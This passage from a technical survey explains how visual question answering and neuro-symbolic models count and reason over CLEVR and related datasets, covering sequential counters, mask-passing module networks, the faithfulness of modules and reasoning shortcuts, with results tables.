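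Questions with two relations are also difficult. "The cube left of the sphere behind the cylinder" involves three objects, and no pair contains all three, so the network has to link the pairs after the sum or rely on cells that already cover more than one object.

### Counting one object at a time

In *Interpretable Counting for Visual Question Answering*, Trott, Xiong and Socher (2017) built a counter that picks objects one at a time. It scores each box from Anderson and colleagues' detector by how well the box fits the question. At each step it counts the highest-scoring box, then adjusts the scores of the remaining boxes. It stops when a learned "stop" score is higher than all the remaining boxes' scores.

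With made-up scores for two cats, one of which has two boxes, the process looks like this:

| | Box 1, first cat | Box 2, first cat again | Box 3, second cat | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| After counting box 1 | counted | −1.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| After counting box 3 | counted | −1.2 | counted | 0.5 |

When comparing two boxes, the counter adjusts the score based on the question and the boxes' positions, overlap and similarity, so it can learn to lower a duplicate's score without a fixed overlap threshold.

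The counter either picks a box or doesn't, so ordinary training can't adjust that choice gradually. Trott and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, guided only by the correct count. The counter tries a random sequence of picks, and the reward is the error of its usual answer minus the error of the random sequence's answer. For example, if the correct count is 2 and the usual answer is 3, a random sequence that gives 2 gets a reward of 1, and those picks become more likely.

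The table compares three systems on 5,000 counting questions from VQA v2. All three use the same detector. The last column is the root-mean-square error, which weights large mistakes heavily.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 1 | 33.8 | 3.74 |
| Sum of fractional scores | 50.2 | 2.37 |
| Soft attention and a classifier | 52.7 | 2.64 |
| Picking one at a time | 57.7 | 2.37 |

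The sequential counter was also better than the fractional sum at choosing boxes of the right kind. But it had trouble with phrases such as "sitting on the bench", perhaps partly because of its design. Only a box that the counter has picked can change the other scores, and every picked box adds one to the count. The counter can't use the bench to find the people sitting on it without also counting the bench, so it has to recognise a sitting person from the contents of that person's box.

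Trott and colleagues also show what they call a "correct failure", in which the counter gave the correct answer, 3, by picking three boxes that had nothing to do with the question. Counting one by one doesn't guarantee counting the right things, but it makes the mistake visible, which a map of attention weights often doesn't.

### Modules that pass masks

A neural module network goes further and follows the question's whole program. In *Transparency by Design*, Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) built one for CLEVR in which the modules pass each other *masks*, grids with a number between 0 and 1 for each image position. For "What color is the cube to the right of the large metal sphere?", it works roughly as follows:

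1. Three attention modules, for "large", "metal" and "sphere", narrow a mask of the whole image down to the sphere.
2. A relation module turns this into a mask of everything to the right of the sphere.
3. Another attention module narrows that down to the cube.
4. A query module multiplies the image features by the mask and extracts the colour, and a classifier turns the result into a word.

Attention modules multiply the features by the incoming mask, so the features of a cube on the wrong side of the sphere reach the next module as zeros. This makes it harder for the network to answer with any cube in the scene. Mascharka and colleagues wrote the "and" and "or" modules by hand, as the smaller and the larger of two mask values. The other modules learn their operations. A query module also does the counting, so the network doesn't pick out objects one at a time.

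The masks come from a sigmoid instead of a softmax, so each position's value is computed independently. Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett had pointed out that softmax makes counting hard. Mascharka and colleagues make the more general point that a mask meaning "this is a car" shouldn't depend on how many other cars there are.

The first version of the model placed faint attention on the background. Training did not discourage this, because the background was empty and the query modules could ignore it. Mascharka and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on the total size of the masks. To measure the effect, they checked whether the centre of each attended region fell on an object that the module was supposed to find. *Precision* is the share of attended regions that passed this check, and *recall* is the share of the correct objects that the module found.

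| Version | Precision | Recall | CLEVR accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 0.86 | 98.7 |
| With the penalty | 0.90 | 0.92 | 98.5 |
| With the penalty and a finer grid | 0.98 | 0.99 | 99.1 |

The penalty more than doubled precision but slightly lowered accuracy, so mask quality and answer accuracy are partly independent. Precision on the foreground alone was already 0.95 at the start, so the low initial precision was less serious than it looks.

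This network was trained on CLEVR's true functional programs, though at test time a separate network generated the program from the question. The advantage of training on true programs is hard to reproduce elsewhere because, as *Answer Them All! Toward Universal Visual Question Answering Models* (2019) points out, datasets of natural images don't come with them.

### A cube module that learned colour

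After training on CoGenT's original colour pairings, the same design scored 98.8 percent on new scenes with those pairings but 75.4 percent on scenes where cubes and cylinders had swapped colours. An earlier module network, whose modules passed each other full feature maps instead of masks, fell from 96.6 to 73.7 percent. Accuracy dropped by about 23 points in both networks, so using masks made little difference to the loss.

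Because the masks are readable, Mascharka and colleagues could locate the fault. The network identified shapes 90 percent of the time in familiar colours and 22 percent of the time in new ones. It identified colours 91 percent of the time in the familiar combinations and 84 percent of the time in the new ones. The "cube" module missed a cyan cube and put some attention on a brown cylinder, which the "brown" module found correctly.

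This lopsided result makes sense given the training data. Spheres come in all eight colours, but cubes and cylinders share none. A shape module can therefore recognise spheres by their outline and tell cubes from cylinders by colour alone, with no mistakes in training. Colour can't be inferred from shape in the same way, because a cube can still be any of four colours, so the colour modules have to learn colour.

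The network may well have followed every step of the program in the right order, but the shortcut was inside one of the steps, which a modular design does not prevent. The design did help to correct it. After further training on 30,000 questions about 3,000 scenes with the swapped colours, the network scored 96.3 percent on the swapped colours and still scored 96.9 percent on the original pairings. The earlier module network had reached 92.7 percent on the swapped colours but dropped to 76.1 percent on the original ones.

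### Plain networks that do almost as well

CLEVR's questions are meant to require several steps of reasoning, but a model that isn't built to reason in steps can answer most of them. The model in *The Visual QA Devil in the Details* (Malinowski and Doersch, 2018) uses a small convolutional network to turn the image into a grid of 16 by 16 cells, then attaches a copy of the question vector to each cell. Four further layers process each cell separately, after which the model sums the cells and classifies the result. It has no attention or modules and doesn't process objects in pairs, yet it scored 95.5 percent, the same as the original Relation Network.

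Its success depends on when the network receives the question. In the "late" versions below, the network processes the image cells before adding the question. *Batch normalisation*, a standard step that rescales the features during training, matters much less. Figures are percentages.

| Network | Question early | Question late |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.5 | 58.0 |
| Plain, without batch normalisation | 94.4 | 56.3 |
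| Relation Network that first discards some of the cells | 98.8 | 57.2 |

When the question is introduced late, the Relation Network does no better than the plain network, although it still processes every pair. Much of the apparent benefit of comparing pairs may have come from introducing the question early.

A question such as "Is the cube the same colour as the sphere?" suggests why the timing of the question matters so much. If each cell receives the question, the cells for the cube and the sphere can put their colours in different parts of their outputs. The sum then keeps the two colours separate, and the final layers can compare them. Without the question, a cell's output can't depend on whether its object matters or in which role, so the sum has to describe the entire scene. On questions that compare attributes, the plain network scored 98.7 percent when it received the question early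 and 55.8 percent, close to guessing, when it received it late.

A network can compare objects after pooling them if it has first sorted them into roles, and doing so isn't a shortcut. It is less clear how the plain network handles "the cube left of the sphere" when there are two cubes, because a cube's cell covers only a small part of the image and usually doesn't include the sphere. The network might pass on the positions of all the candidates, or it might use a rule such as taking the leftmost cube. Malinowski and Doersch report only ordinary CLEVR accuracy, which isn't enough to tell which method the network uses.

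Late fusion may lower accuracy less on datasets where more of the answers can be guessed from the wording of the questions. *Answer Them All!* offers some support for this, reporting that removing early fusion from its network lowered accuracy by almost 20 points on CLEVR but only 4 on VQA v2. The questions in VQA v2 also involve fewer reasoning steps, which could explain the difference equally well.

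The highest CLEVR score that *Answer Them All!* mentions is 99.8 percent, for Neural-Symbolic VQA, which uses a question parser and highly specialised image features. Johnson and colleagues' warning about systems built only for CLEVR's world may apply here. A CLEVR score between 95 and 100 percent is very little evidence of how a network gets its answers.

### Modules that do each other's work

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked module outputs on photographs. The task, from a dataset called NLVR2, is to decide whether a sentence is true of a pair of images. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

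```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

The `find` module should give a high probability to every box with a dog, and `filter` should keep only the boxes with black dogs. Subramanian and colleagues call a network *faithful* if each module does the job its name indicates. Experts marked the correct boxes for every module in 536 examples, and Subramanian and colleagues compared these with the boxes to which the modules gave a probability above 0.5. They report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match. With the detector's boxes, the highest possible score is 0.89.

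All the networks received the correct program for every sentence, so any fault had to be in the modules. The choice of counting module made a large difference:

- The most flexible one takes a weighted sum of the boxes' features and feeds it through further layers.
- The simplest one adds up the probabilities and has nothing to learn.
- The third is Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett's counting component, which removes duplicate boxes but doesn't use their visual features.

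| Network | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7 | |
| Flexible counting module | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Sum of probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Counting component | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Counting component, with both remedies | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The network with the flexible counting module was the most accurate of the modular networks and by far the least faithful. In one example, its `find` module gave meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes, but the count was still right. The box features come from a large transformer that has already combined the whole sentence with the whole image, so a flexible counting module may be able to get the answer from them regardless of what `find` outputs. Training can't improve `find` if its output doesn't affect the answer.

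Simply adding up the probabilities removes this shortcut. When three boxes have a probability of 1 and the right count is 2, the only way to reduce the error is to lower one of the probabilities, which trains `find` and `filter` directly. The drawback is that twenty irrelevant boxes at 5 percent each add 1 to the count of dogs. The counting component can learn to ignore such boxes.

The first of the two remedies in the last row addresses information leaking between words. In a transformer, the vector for "car" in "red car" can also contain "red", so `find[car]` may learn to find only red cars, making `filter[red]` redundant. In a picture of llamas that weren't eating, `find[llamas]` found none, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating. To prevent this, Subramanian and colleagues removed the other words before computing each module's input. The second remedy was to pretrain `find`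 and `filter` on simple GQA questions for which the correct boxes are known.

Even with both remedies, faithfulness was only about half of what the boxes allowed. The least faithful network also tended to do best on new kinds of sentences, when Subramanian and colleagues trained on short programs and tested on long ones, or tested on new combinations of modules. This is some evidence against the view that doing the right steps improves generalisation, though a faithfulness of 0.47 may be too low for the benefit to appear. In a similar experiment on text, networks learned questions about maximums and were tested on questions about minimums. Training the modules on their own intermediate outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3.

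### Right answers from swapped concepts

Counting modules can take over the work of other modules because they are flexible. A *neuro-symbolic* model removes that flexibility. A neural network extracts *concepts* from the image, such as the material of each object, and fixed logical rules compute the answer from them. The rules are correct by construction, so the model only has to learn the concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows that the network can still learn a *reasoning shortcut*, in which it gets the answers right with the wrong concepts.

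Consider scenes with two objects, each metal or rubber, and the question "Are they the same material or different?" Training provides only the answers. A network that calls all metal objects rubber and all rubber objects metal makes no mistakes:

| True materials | Right answer | Materials the network reads | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| metal, metal | same | rubber, rubber | same |
| metal, rubber | different | rubber, metal | different |
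| rubber, metal | different | metal, rubber | different |
| rubber, rubber | same | metal, metal | same |

The table covers every possible scene, so more data can't help. Unlike the shortcuts in earlier sections, this one never fails on the training question, but it does fail when someone reuses the concepts for another question. Asked how many objects are metal, the network would answer 0 when both are metal and 2 when neither is.

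Marconato and colleagues give a formula for how many such mappings a task allows. Let $g$ be the true concepts in a scene, $\beta$ the rules that turn concepts into an answer, and $\alpha$ a mapping from true concepts to the ones the network reads. The number of mappings that fit the training data perfectly is

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\}$$

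where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One of these mappings is the intended one, and the rest are reasoning shortcuts. In the example there are four possible scenes, and each can pass for either of the two with the same answer, which gives $2^4 = 16$ mappings. If the same network reads each object separately, only two remain, the right one and the swap.

The formula also allows a comparison of possible remedies for this example:

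| What training includes | Mappings if the network reads both objects together | Mappings if it reads each object separately |
|---|---|---|
| same or different | 16 | 2 |
| same or different, and the concepts must allow the network to reconstruct the image | 4 | 2 |
| how many are metal | 4 | 1 |
| same or different, and the material of the left object | 1 | 1 |

Reconstruction prevents the network from merging two scenes into one description, but it can't detect a network that consistently swaps the material labels. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of reconstruction. Asking for the number of metal objects rules out the swap, but a network that reads both objects together can still exchange the materials of the left and right objects. Naming one object's material removes the remaining ambiguity.

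### Which remedies hold up

Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model to tell whether the number of 1s among three bits is odd or even, using training data that contained every combination. They trained until each kind had 30 nearly perfect runs, and every run had learned a reasoning shortcut. When they made the models read each bit separately, no run learned one. The theory predicts this if the same network reads each bit, since flipping all three bits turns an odd number of 1s into an even one. Flipping two bits doesn't change whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so that shortcut would still have been possible in a two-bit task, and the remedy worked partly because of the choice of task.

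Reading objects separately was not enough to prevent shortcuts when the training data lacked some combinations. In one test, models added two handwritten digits but trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even digits or two odd ones. The models scored between 85 and 99 percent on the sums but below 1 percent on recognising the digits. No single remedy worked for all three kinds of model. Labelling some of the digits and encouraging varied predictions together raised digit recognition to 88 percent in one kind and 99 percent in another, but only to 42 percent in the third.

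Training on two tasks at once was more dependable. On a small set of digit pairs, models that learned only to add recognised almost none of the digits correctly, while models that learned to add and multiply the same digits recognised 98 to nearly 100 percent of them.

CLEVR probably benefits from the same effect. Its 90 question families test each concept in many ways, which may be why the masks in *Transparency by Design* mostly highlighted the right objects even though nobody labelled those objects in training. The formula also fits the failure on CoGenT, even though that network's modules are learned and the theory assumes fixed rules. The condition in the formula covers only combinations that occur in training. Eight of the 24 pairings of shape and colour never occur there, so a network can mistake a cyan cube for a cylinder and still answer every training question correctly.

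Real driving scenes were harder. A model had to choose between actions such as stopping and moving forward, using 21 concepts such as red lights and pedestrians. It scored 71.4 percent on the actions and 39.4 percent on the concepts. Adding labels for the concepts raised the concept score to 60.5 percent but lowered the action score to 68.2 percent. A model that confuses pedestrians with red lights can still choose the right action, because both require stopping. The confusion becomes a problem if someone reuses the model in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency.

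Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, survey the remedies tried since. Labelling concepts, training on extra tasks and processing each object separately all provably reduce the number of possible shortcuts, but encouraging varied predictions has no such guarantee. On CLEVR-type scenes, the survey lists two remedies, concept labels and *prototypes*, that prevented all reasoning shortcuts. Most of the others are still untested there. On the driving scenes, none of the four remedies tested succeeded completely.

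Prototypes require less labelling. The network compares each new object with a few labelled examples and assigns the concept of the nearest ones. If metal and rubber objects already form separate groups in the network's features, one labelled metal object is enough to identify the metal group. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that one labelled example per concept raised concept scores from 4 to 96 percent on a digit task like the one with even and odd pairs, and from 25 to 94 percent on a task about patterns of shapes.

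A designer can also check a task for shortcuts before training a model. One tool in the survey estimates how many shortcuts a task allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the task as a set of constraints and traces shortcuts to symmetries among them, such as two digits that can be swapped without changing any of the required sums. The survey describes a procedure of this type that determines whether the intended mapping is the only one that satisfies the constraints.

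If a shortcut can't be ruled out, a model's probabilities can at least show which concepts are doubtful. For a metal object on the left and a rubber one on the right, a model that can't distinguish the correct mapping from one that swaps the two materials should give "metal, rubber" and "rubber, metal" a probability of 0.5 each. Many models can't do this because they predict each object's material independently. With 0.5 for each material, all four combinations get 0.25, so the model gives the right answer, "different", a probability of only 0.5. One solution is to train five to ten concept readers that each get the answers right but differ as much as possible. The concepts on which they disagree are the ones to label first.

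All of this assumes that the rules are known. A model that also learns the rules, as neural module networks do to some extent, can combine wrong concepts with wrong rules that cancel out their effect. In the survey, Marconato and colleagues call these combinations *joint reasoning shortcuts*. They can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts, and labelling the concepts doesn't always remove them, because a model can recognise every object correctly and still learn the wrong rule.

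The survey's claims about vision-language models (VLMs) are only expectations. Pretraining on huge numbers of captioned images probably works like a mixture of concept labels and extra tasks, since a model that swapped metal and rubber would soon contradict its captions. Kamath and colleagues found that captions contain much less information about spatial relations, so pretraining should help less with "left" and "right" than with materials and colours. The theory can't yet confirm or refute these expectations, because it applies to models with a separate layer of named concepts, which VLMs lack.
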